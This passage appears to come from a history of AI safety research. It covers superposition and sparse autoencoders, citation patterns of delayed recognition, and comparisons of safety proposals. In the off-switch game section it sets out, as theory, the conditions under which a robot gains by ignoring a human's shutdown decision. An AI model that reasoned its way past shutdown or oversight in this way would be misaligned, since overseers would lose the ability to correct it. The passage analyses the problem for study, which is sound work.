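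The most popular explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. People had suggested this for years before "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that training can produce it in tiny networks. Researchers then worked extensively on *sparse autoencoders*, which are networks trained to separate the overlapping features.

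### Word senses as overlapping directions

Some of the mathematics came from neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed *sparse coding* in the 1990s. Sparse coding describes each input as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. For example, a small patch of a photograph might be the sum of three edges chosen from hundreds.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to *word vectors*, which represent each word as a list of typically a few hundred numbers. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, but it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum:

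v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + α₃ v(physical act)

The vectors on the right are the ones each sense would have if it were a separate word. In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. If "tie" meant clothing in 70% of its uses and a drawn match in the rest, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

There are infinitely many ways to split one vector into a sum, so the senses of "tie" can't be found from its vector alone. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions that would let them build every word's vector from only a few of them. Because there are far fewer directions than words, "shoe", "jacket" and one sense of "tie" have to share a clothing direction.

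To test the weighted sum, they merged pairs of unrelated words into made-up words and trained vectors for the made-up words. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 30,000 pairs, it was still at least 0.75.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues suggested a similar reason why InceptionV1 mixes its car feature into dog neurons. The mixing would free other neurons for more important tasks, and it would do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers could still tell them apart. This explanation of one circuit was plausible, but nobody could check it because nobody knew the network's true features.

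### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by making up the features themselves. They gave a small network a list *x* of *n* features, made it squeeze them into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and trained it to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Wᵀ is the same grid turned on its side, b is a list of biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss, summed over inputs and features, is

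L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

I_i is the *importance* of feature i, meaning how heavily an error in it counts. Each feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates the real world, where most images contain no dog and most sentences don't mention any given person.

Without the ReLU, the network always keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest. With it, the result depends on sparsity. For five features of differing importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found:

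| How often each feature is zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network computes 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Adding a bias of −0.31 also removes the interference with the neighbours, but lowers the active feature's output to 0.69. The bias reduces the squared error from about 0.19 to about 0.10.

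The network can do better by also lengthening the directions. If they are 1.2 times as long and the bias is about −0.45, a feature at full strength comes out as 1 and all the others as 0. But a feature with a value of 0.3 also comes out as 0. Training produced a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

The scheme fails when several features are active together. Suppose the first and third features are both 1, with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31. The network outputs 0 for both of them and 0.31 for the second feature, which is actually 0. Sparsity makes the pentagon worthwhile because features are active together less often. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, two or more of the five are active in 26% of inputs, compared with only 8% if each is zero 90% of the time.

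Importance matters too, as two features sharing one dimension show. In a simplified version, features are either 0 or 1 and there is no bias. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and the second has importance I compared with 1 for the first. If the network drops the second feature, its average loss is I*p*. If it stores the two in opposite directions, they cancel when both are active, which costs (1 + I)*p*². Storing both is better when

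p < I / (1 + I)

An equally important second feature is worth storing if it is active less than half the time. One a tenth as important must be active less than about 9% of the time. The best choice switches abruptly at the boundary. Elhage and colleagues saw similar jumps in trained networks and compared them to phase changes in physics.

In "Toy Models of Superposition", a network trained to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions arranged them into opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that this was "too elegant to be true" outside the toy setting. The paper also showed that networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Computing an absolute value normally takes two neurons per feature, but a network with 40 neurons learned to do it approximately for more than 40 features.

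### Claims about real networks, and the first readers

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed that real networks noisily imitate much larger ones in which every neuron has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues said their experiments proved superposition only in toy networks and that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They did point to some evidence consistent with superposition in real networks. In InceptionV1, for example, neurons with mixed meanings become more common in later layers, whose features are probably rarer. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that its geometry would. They left several questions open, including how to test for superposition in a real network and whether it would go away in large enough models.

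The researchers were interested in superposition mainly because of safety. Someone who could list every feature in a model could start to make claims about all of them, such as that no feature related to deception takes part in a certain circuit. This might even catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. One way to get such a list was to train models without superposition, which would probably make them perform worse. The other was to leave the model alone and find its feature directions afterwards by sparse coding. But nobody knew how many features to look for, and a large language model might need a dictionary of features a thousand or more times larger than the layer of neurons it described.

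Specialists took "Toy Models of Superposition" seriously at once. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of the results. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI found the results "surprisingly easy to replicate" and thought they might be very important for training interpretable models. The commenters had already discussed the work with Elhage's team, so their enthusiasm isn't representative of wider opinion. Their replications are better evidence, because they wrote their own code from a description in an early draft.

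In its replication, Redwood also found that the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature depend heavily on the network's activation function. In his, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for two features in one dimension and an arrangement that the original paper had missed, in which the two features point in nearly the same direction.

Readers also corrected the paper's account of where the idea of superposition came from, as they had with the logit lens. The September 2022 version didn't mention Arora and colleagues' work on word senses. A later version of the web page calls that work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that the researchers know of.

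Neel Nanda tested the assumption that features are directions. Researchers had trained a transformer on moves from Othello games and found that a simple linear method couldn't read the board from its activations, which seemed to count against the assumption. Olah predicted that the model might still store the board linearly, using different features. Nanda found that it did, with each square labelled "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white. The result supports linear features in a small model, but it doesn't show that features overlap.

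### Separating the features again

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the squeezing. It takes a network's activations *h*, expands them into a much longer list *f*, and rebuilds *h* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

The penalty λ Σ f_i pushes most entries of *f* to zero, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from a few active entries. Each column of W_d is then a candidate feature direction. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the values of genuine features. If a feature's true value is 1 and no other feature interferes, minimising (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9.

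In late 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture tried sparse autoencoders on synthetic data and recovered features almost identical to the true ones. They reported the work in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, perhaps because the autoencoders were too small or hadn't trained for long enough.

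In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and a group at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken, got more convincing results from small language models. Many of the features they found each responded to a single recognisable thing. *What are polysemantic neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Olah as saying superposition was "now primarily an engineering problem". Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals.

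In May 2024 Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model claimed to be the bridge. A month later OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Researchers choose the number of features before training, so these figures don't measure how many concepts a model contains. About two thirds of Anthropic's 34 million features never became active in a large sample of text.

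### The negative results

Researchers often test whether a network represents something by using a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations with labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on this. Their features add no information to the activations, but with few labels, picking out one relevant feature should be easier than fitting thousands of weights.

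*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on many datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels. On average, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary linear probe in every condition. Simpler methods were just as good at detecting misleading correlations and badly labelled datasets, tasks at which the autoencoders had at first seemed good. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that promising results repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger baseline, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

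Earlier evidence for practical benefits was limited. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists a few successes, such as finding and removing bias in a classifier, but each came from a single example.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes again did better than sparse autoencoders, and the team made basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are less independent than they look. But the DeepMind team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and had reason to hope for a better result.

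Both studies tested autoencoders on things people already knew to look for. A probe for harmful intent requires someone to think of harmful intent and collect examples of it. Autoencoders were meant to find features nobody had thought of, which a probe can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out benefits on other tasks.

A result from February 2026 is more worrying for that purpose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Sharkey's group had recovered nearly all of theirs in 2022, so the outcome depends on how researchers construct the data and train the autoencoder. The 9% figure is therefore not an estimate for language models. But the result means that a readable set of features may be far from complete,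 and the original safety argument needed a complete list.

In 2026, sparse autoencoders are still useful for generating hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways. OpenAI used one to find the "toxic persona" feature, which strengthens or weakens emergent misalignment, and circuit tracing uses closely related networks.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

Overlapping features let an attacker change a network's output by making many small changes to its input. In a toy network without superposition, the output for the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with the first by 0.05. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.01 in the right direction moves the output by 0.5. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the interference stays small.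 Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic in 2014 to explain how tiny changes to pixels add up.

Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy networks by calculating the most damaging change to the input that was a tenth the size of the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against changes 80% as large as the input.

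Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition would also explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate, since they would have to give up some features. But they were reluctant to say how much superposition matters in practice, because there were good explanations that didn't involve it. One was Ilyas and colleagues' theory that networks rely on fragile patterns that do predict the label. Elhage and colleagues asked whether superposition might itself produce those patterns.

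In Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment, a new network learned to classify ordinary images from fragile patterns alone. This makes it harder to believe that the patterns were just accidental overlaps inside the first network. Superposition could explain the result only if different networks tend to overlap the same features. That is possible, since correlations in the data influenced which features overlapped in the toy networks.

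Two later papers develop the idea. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that a network's negative biases can suppress interference only while the total interference stays small. An attacker can push the total past that limit, and false activations then pass to the next layer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that real networks fit many possible outputs into few dimensions. The image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 classes using 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. Some overlap is unavoidable in such networks, but that alone doesn't show that attackers exploit it. Stronger evidence would be a real network that became more robust when researchers reduced its superposition and changed nothing else.

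### If sparse autoencoders disappoint

Sparse autoencoders could fail even if real networks use superposition, because the method also assumes that penalizing activity is enough to find the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues' result counts against that assumption, not against superposition, since they put the true features into the data themselves. The probing results are harder to interpret. An autoencoder might do worse than a linear probe because it found the wrong features, or because the network doesn't store the concept as a sparse feature.

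There is independent reason to doubt parts of the toy model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways in which a neuron could end up with mixed meanings. To multiply two numbers, for instance, a network can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A neuron that computes *x* + *y* is active when either number is large, so it seems to have two meanings even though the network hasn't squeezed anything into too few dimensions. Features also might not be directions. The post's author still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of the neurons with mixed meanings in real models.

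The post also argues that the toy model treats small overlaps too harshly, because its loss penalises any positive interference, however slight. A space with *d* dimensions could hold at most 2*d* features if networks avoided all positive overlap, as in the two opposite pairs in two dimensions, but the number grows exponentially with *d* if they can ignore overlaps below some small threshold. Google DeepMind found that autoencoders that effectively round small activations to zero outperformed plain ones, which the post takes as a sign that real networks ignore small overlaps.

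The toy model showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that the amount depends on how rare and how important the features are. It may be wrong about the details, and it was never strong evidence about language models. It also popularised a way of testing interpretability methods on data with known features, which researchers can keep using even if sparse autoencoders fail. The plan to make a model safer by listing all its features is more doubtful, because it depends on a method that finds nearly all of them.

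## What citation records show about delayed recognition

*Delayed recognition* means that a work drew little attention for years and much more later. Citation counts can show whether this happened, at least for work that citation indexes cover. It is different from a delay in getting a method to work. Debate, for example, had to wait for better language models, but researchers did not necessarily ignore the proposal in the meantime.

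### Sleeping beauties

In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, the citation researcher van Raan (2004) gave papers that are recognized late their usual name, "sleeping beauties", and searched about 20 million articles to find out how common they are. Scientists had often told evaluators that their neglected papers were ahead of their time, as Mendel's had been, and he wanted to check how often that happens.

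Under his definition, a paper sleeps for five to ten years, then wakes up and collects more than 20 citations in the next four years. A paper in deep sleep gets at most one citation a year on average, and one in lighter sleep gets between one and two. Citations by a paper's own authors don't count. Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then woke up, and another 311 did so after a lighter sleep.

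Van Raan summarised his results in a formula for the number of sleeping beauties N:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) · c_s^(2.5) · c_w^(−6.6)

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that gets few or no citations for years and is then cited much more often. Sleeping beauties that go unnoticed for twice as long are about 6.5 times rarer, and those with twice as many citations after being noticed are about 97 times rarer. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) found that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty.

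The most extreme case van Raan found was a 1986 physics paper by L. J. Romans, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague then remembered the paper. Since physicists returned to it only after the rediscovery, the paper may have had little counterfactual impact despite being ahead of its time.

Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, published a paper on delayed recognition in 1980. According to *The man who studied delayed recognition, and then suffered it* (2026), which describes a preprint by Tariq Ahmad Mir and Marcel Ausloos, Garfield's paper had only about ten citations by 2004.

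### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan had to choose his thresholds, and a slightly different choice would give a different list. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided this by giving every paper a score, the *beauty coefficient* B. It compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its best year:

ℓ_t = c₀ + (c_m − c₀) · t / t_m

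B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to t_m

A paper receives c_t citations in year t after publication, and its yearly count peaks at c_m in year t_m. For each year, the formula divides the gap between the line and the actual count by that count, or by 1 if there were no citations. B is the sum of the results.

Suppose a paper gets 2, 4, 4, 6 and 30 citations in its first five years:

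| Year | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 | 17 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient is about 7.1. A paper whose citations rose steadily (2, 9, 16, 23 and 30) would score zero. One whose citations rose quickly and then levelled out (2, 20, 26, 28 and 30) would score about −1.1. Ke and colleagues also define an awakening year, when the count is furthest from the line. In the example this is year 3, just before the jump.

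They calculated B for more than 22 million papers. About 1% scored 33 or more, and the highest score was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper that woke up in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a common way of simplifying data, scored 3,978 and also woke up in 2002. No gap in the scores separated sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Anyone listing sleeping beauties therefore has to choose a cut-off, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out.

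Chance doesn't explain the high scores. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, the highest score was 30. With the real citations, one paper scored 1,722. Many top sleeping beauties began to attract citations because researchers in another discipline discovered them. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

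One weakness of the coefficient that matters for alignment research is that it isn't final until a paper's citations have peaked. If the paper in the example gets 60 citations in the following year, its score rises from 7.1 to 13.4, even though its early citation counts haven't changed.

The other is that B mostly measures the shape of the curve. Counts of 200, 400, 400, 600 and 3,000 also give 7.1, because the gaps and the counts they are divided by are all 100 times larger. A paper with 20 citations in each of its first eight years and 2,000 in the ninth would score about 346, enough to rank among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers in the study. Yet by van Raan's definition it never slept, since 20 citations a year is ten times his limit. His method deliberately leaves out papers that are well cited from the start and increasingly cited for a long time, which he called "Classics".

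### Was the 2017 preferences paper a sleeping beauty?

Christiano and colleagues posted their paper on learning from human preferences on 12 June 2017. *Statistics on most cited papers in recent years of each conferences* lists it with 22 citations, tied for 27th to 30th place among that year's NIPS papers. The list is undated but apparently comes from early 2018, since its newest papers are from that year and have few citations. The ranking was a good start, since the conference had received 3,240 submissions, according to NIPS's *opening remarks*.

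The paper had 22 citations in less than a year, too many for a sleep in van Raan's sense unless more than half were self-citations. Even his lighter sleep allows at most ten citations in five years.

Its position improved later. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a company that ranks papers automatically, placed it 15th among papers from its conference in *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026). Here it is beside two other papers from that conference: the one that introduced the transformer, and PointNet++, a method for processing 3D shapes.

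| Paper | Citations, about early 2018 | Rank then | Rank in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Is All You Need | 162 | 2nd | 1st |
| PointNet++ | 48 | 7th | 5th |
| Learning from human preferences | 22 | Tied 27th to 30th | 15th |

At least 26 papers ranked above it in the early list and only 14 in the later one, so it overtook at least 12, though it started from a strong position. The two rankings aren't strictly comparable, because Paper Digest's also counts citations in patents, according to its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026).

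Older editions of the ranking can't show a position below 15th, because both Paper Digest's *Most Influential NIPS Papers* (2021) and its September 2025 edition list only 15 papers for each year. Two rankings eight years apart also aren't enough to calculate a beauty coefficient, which requires a citation count for every year up to the peak.

### Correcting for a growing field

An enormous rise in citations is weak evidence that people overlooked a paper at first, because machine learning has grown so fast that nearly every well-known paper from 2017 has a citation curve that looks like delayed recognition. The transformer paper had 162 citations in the early list and was already the second most cited paper at its conference. By 2025 it had more than 173,000, according to the encyclopedia article *Attention Is All You Need*. That is a thousandfold increase, though the two counts may come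 from different indexes.

Newer papers probably also gain citations faster early on. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, had 964 citations according to undated lecture slides, while the 2017 paper had 22 in about early 2018. Some of the difference may be because DPO had more time to collect citations or was easier to use, but far more people were also working on preference training by then.

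One correction is to divide a paper's yearly citations by the number of papers the field published that year. Suppose the field in the earlier example published 100, 200, 200, 300 and 1,500 papers over the five years. The paper's 2, 4, 4, 6 and 30 citations then come to two per 100 papers every year, and its coefficient falls from 7.1 to zero. Van Raan made a similar correction, but the number of publications in his database grew much more slowly, by about 59% between 1980 and 2000.

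The result depends on what counts as the field. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, searched for papers by keyword and excluded terms that were too broad. It used "adversarial inputs" and "unsafe exploration" but not "distributional shift", so it could easily have missed some work on distributional shift, one of the five problems from the 2016 list. The newest large study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), covers 1,780 papers on AI safety. Of these, 383 came from an earlier review and the other 1,397 came mostly from the websites of 35 chosen organisations, along with some individual researchers. Choosing different organisations would change the field's apparent size and growth.

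Comparing papers from the same conference and year avoids some of this, since they are equally old and all benefited from the growth of machine learning. But some areas grew faster than others, and the 2017 paper may have risen partly because language models became the busiest part of the field. Correcting for that too would go too far if the paper helped cause the growth, because it would remove some of the influence being measured.

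Citations suggest that adversarial examples also gained recognition early. In the early 2018 list, five of the first 18 entries among the 2017 preprints were about attacks on classifiers or defences against them. Madry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training was ninth, with 84 citations. Researchers had therefore built an active research area on the 2013 discovery within about four years. They changed their minds about why the discovery mattered, but they didn't ignore it.

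Most of the other cases are too recent for van Raan's test. The test requires five years of sleep and four of waking, or nine calendar years in total, so even a result from 2018 can't meet it until the end of 2026. Eight of the eleven results in this history date from 2018 or later. Some were slow to become useful, but it is too early to call any of them a sleeping beauty.

### What the counts leave out

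Blog posts are the biggest gap in citation records. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers often discuss the latest work in preprints and blogs. But they had to exclude blog posts, which usually lack the structured information, such as an abstract, that their analysis needs. The logit lens and the first posts on attribution patching and activation steering would therefore be missing from their data, however many people used them. Indexes also miss readers who change their minds without writing a paper. In January 2021, for example, the blogger who wrote *human preferences* (2021), and who had at first skipped the 2017 paper, was convinced that learned rewards which keep updating would have to replace fixed ones.

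The data on formal papers have gaps too. OpenAlex, a free index of research, gives yearly citation counts only for the last ten years, according to its *Work object* documentation. A search in 2026 for the 2013 paper on adversarial examples would miss its first few years, the years that would show whether people neglected it. OpenAlex also leaves out years with no citations, so anyone computing a beauty coefficient has to put the zeros back, because those years can add a lot to the score. In *Total works and cites don't match sums in counts by year* (2025), a doctoral student reported that an author's yearly counts didn't add up to the listed total. The ten-year limit could explain the mismatch for anyone with older citations.

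People also use methods without citing them. A company can train a chatbot on human preferences, probably one of the most important uses of the 2017 method, and publish nothing about it. Researchers who do publish may cite the variant they used, such as DPO, but not the work it came from. As a method spreads, both habits make citation counts understate its influence.

Citations can also overstate how much a paper's ideas matter. Some researchers cite a paper because everyone else in their area does, and a citation count can't separate them from researchers whose work depended on it. Ke and colleagues describe two papers that people came to cite for something other than their original purpose. Garfield's 1955 proposal for a citation index was rarely cited for almost 50 years, and after 2000 the papers citing it were often about the *impact factor*, a measure of how often other papers cite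 a journal. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in small groups went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. Its citations rose sharply when network scientists began using the social network it described to test methods for finding communities in data, which they could do whether or not Zachary's theory of conflict was right.

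## What set these results apart, and whether their value could have been seen early

Citation counts come too late for someone deciding which of this year's papers to read or fund. That person has to judge the work itself, and so needs to know which features of past successes were unusual. Given Geddes's warning about studying only successes, the eleven results need a comparison group. Six ideas from 2016 to 2018 make a reasonable one. They interested much the same readers, and researchers still discuss most of them, but as far as outsiders can tell, developers haven't used them to train or test their main models.

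### Six ideas that stayed out of practice

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a formal model of how a machine could learn what a person wants. The model is a game in which a human and a robot earn the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and parameters that only the human knows. The robot has to work out those parameters from what the human does, so the human has a reason to teach it.

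Solving the game took a great deal of computation, because a strategy for the human has to specify an action for every value that θ might take. With 5 actions and 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) combinations at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential growth and could then solve what they called "non-trivial problems". *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) extended the idea to cases where the human and the robot do different jobs. But someone still had to specify the possible values of θ, which is hard for a task like summarising a book. The 2017 preference method used a neural network to represent the reward instead.

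*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell's group, asks when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, which is worth U to the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A human who always judges correctly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)]

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth at least as much as acting immediately, which is worth E[U], or switching off, which is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 6. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting. If the human in this example makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p*, so the robot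 does better by ignoring the human once *p* is above 40%.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic. That same year, Ryan Carey objected that a robot might ignore the switch if its set of possible reward functions left out the true one. Theorists still use the game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) calls it "seminal" and treats it as a special case of a broader model. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved again in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The game is therefore foundational for a small branch of theory, but not for how developers build AI systems.

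Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied a related problem in 2016: interruptions can distort what an agent learns. Under their definition, as restated in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite being stopped during training, it learns a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), some *off-policy* methods, which can learn about the best action even when the agent took a different one, already have this property. *On-policy* methods, which learn from the agent's current behaviour, don't, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. The most encouraging result was therefore about off-policy methods, but developers later trained language models on human feedback mostly with on-policy methods.

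Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers*, also from 2016, were an alternative to agents that always choose the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the plans a person might plausibly make, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of it. This makes a disaster at most 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution. If the plans people make have a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a random choice from the top 1% has at most a one in ten thousand chance. In 2016 nobody had a good model of the plans people might make. Language models now provide something close to one, and best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied in 2022, works much like a quantilizer.

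Impact measures were meant to solve the side effects problem from the 2016 list. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for making states of the world unreachable, so it would receive a larger penalty for breaking a vase than for moving a chair. They tested this in small grid worlds. The last member of the group is *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A donor who surveyed the field a year later found only one paper that both cited and used its test environments.

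### Comparing the two groups

The table scores each result on six features. "Mainstream" means the work used kinds of neural network and training common at the time. A reusable part is something other people could run or copy, and a definition or a plan counts as "partly". Code counts if it came out with the work or within a few months. The last column shows whether the original researchers kept working on the idea, which takes a year or two to observe. Anyone scoring the results today knows how each idea turned out, so close calls also count as "partly".

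| Result | Mainstream | Removes a stated obstacle | Reusable part | Gains from larger models | Code | Researchers continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundational** | | | | | | |
| Adversarial examples, 2013 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Concrete problems, 2016 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Debate and amplification, 2018 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
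| Reward modeling agenda, 2018 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human feedback on language, 2019 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Circuits, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logit lens, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Goal misgeneralization, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Induction heads, 2021 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Superposition, 2022 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
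| **Comparison** | | | | | | |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Off-switch game, 2016 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Safe interruptibility, 2016 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Quantilizers, 2016 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| AI Safety Gridworlds, 2017 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impact measures, 2018 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

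Releasing code became more common over these years, so the fairest comparison is between results from 2016 to 2018. Four of those became foundational and six didn't. Released code, reusable parts and continued work hardly distinguish the two groups. Whether a result removed a stated obstacle doesn't distinguish them either, although it explains well why the 2017 preferences paper succeeded.

Two features separate the four foundational results from the six others. Three of the four used or extended mainstream deep learning, compared with one of the six. Three of the four also described methods that should improve as models improve, while only quantilizers, among the six, partly fit that description. This second feature is useful mainly for judging training methods, since the work on circuits became foundational even though larger networks don't make circuits easier to read.

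This is thin evidence. Christiano or Leike worked on each of the preferences paper, debate, amplification and the reward modeling agenda, which all develop the idea of learning from human judgment, so they are closer to one success than to three separate ones. Using mainstream technology isn't enough for success either, as the gridworlds show. Also in 2017, William Saunders and colleagues used much the same technology as the preferences paper to train a network to block catastrophic actions in Atari games by learning from a human overseer. They concluded that their method wouldn't scale.

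### What a careful reader wrote at the time

The best contemporary record comes from a donor, writing as Larks, who read each year's AI safety papers to decide which organisations to fund. In the December 2016 survey, *2017 ai risk literature review and charity*, Larks called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* arguably the best paper of the year. Larks's five most valuable papers also included the work on safe interruptibility and three theoretical papers, one of which, *Logical Induction*, describes how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Of the five, only *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became foundational for practice.

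Larks was judging something slightly different, counterfactual impact, and used a rough test for it: whether researchers outside AI safety would have been unlikely to write the paper. This favoured abstract theory, since hardly anyone outside the field was doing it. Larks also preferred theorems to overviews because theorems accumulate, whereas a new overview tends to replace the last one. This view of overviews was a good prediction about the 2016 list, whose five categories other researchers reorganised within two years.

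In the same survey, Larks identified the main risk in betting on theory, saying that general AI could easily arrive in a way that made MIRI's theoretical programme unworkable, for example "if the answer is just to add enough layers to your neural net". Larks still planned to give more to MIRI than to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, partly because nobody else would do MIRI's work. So at least one reader in 2016 had noticed the feature that best separates the two groups, but reasonably gave it less weight than it now seems to deserve.

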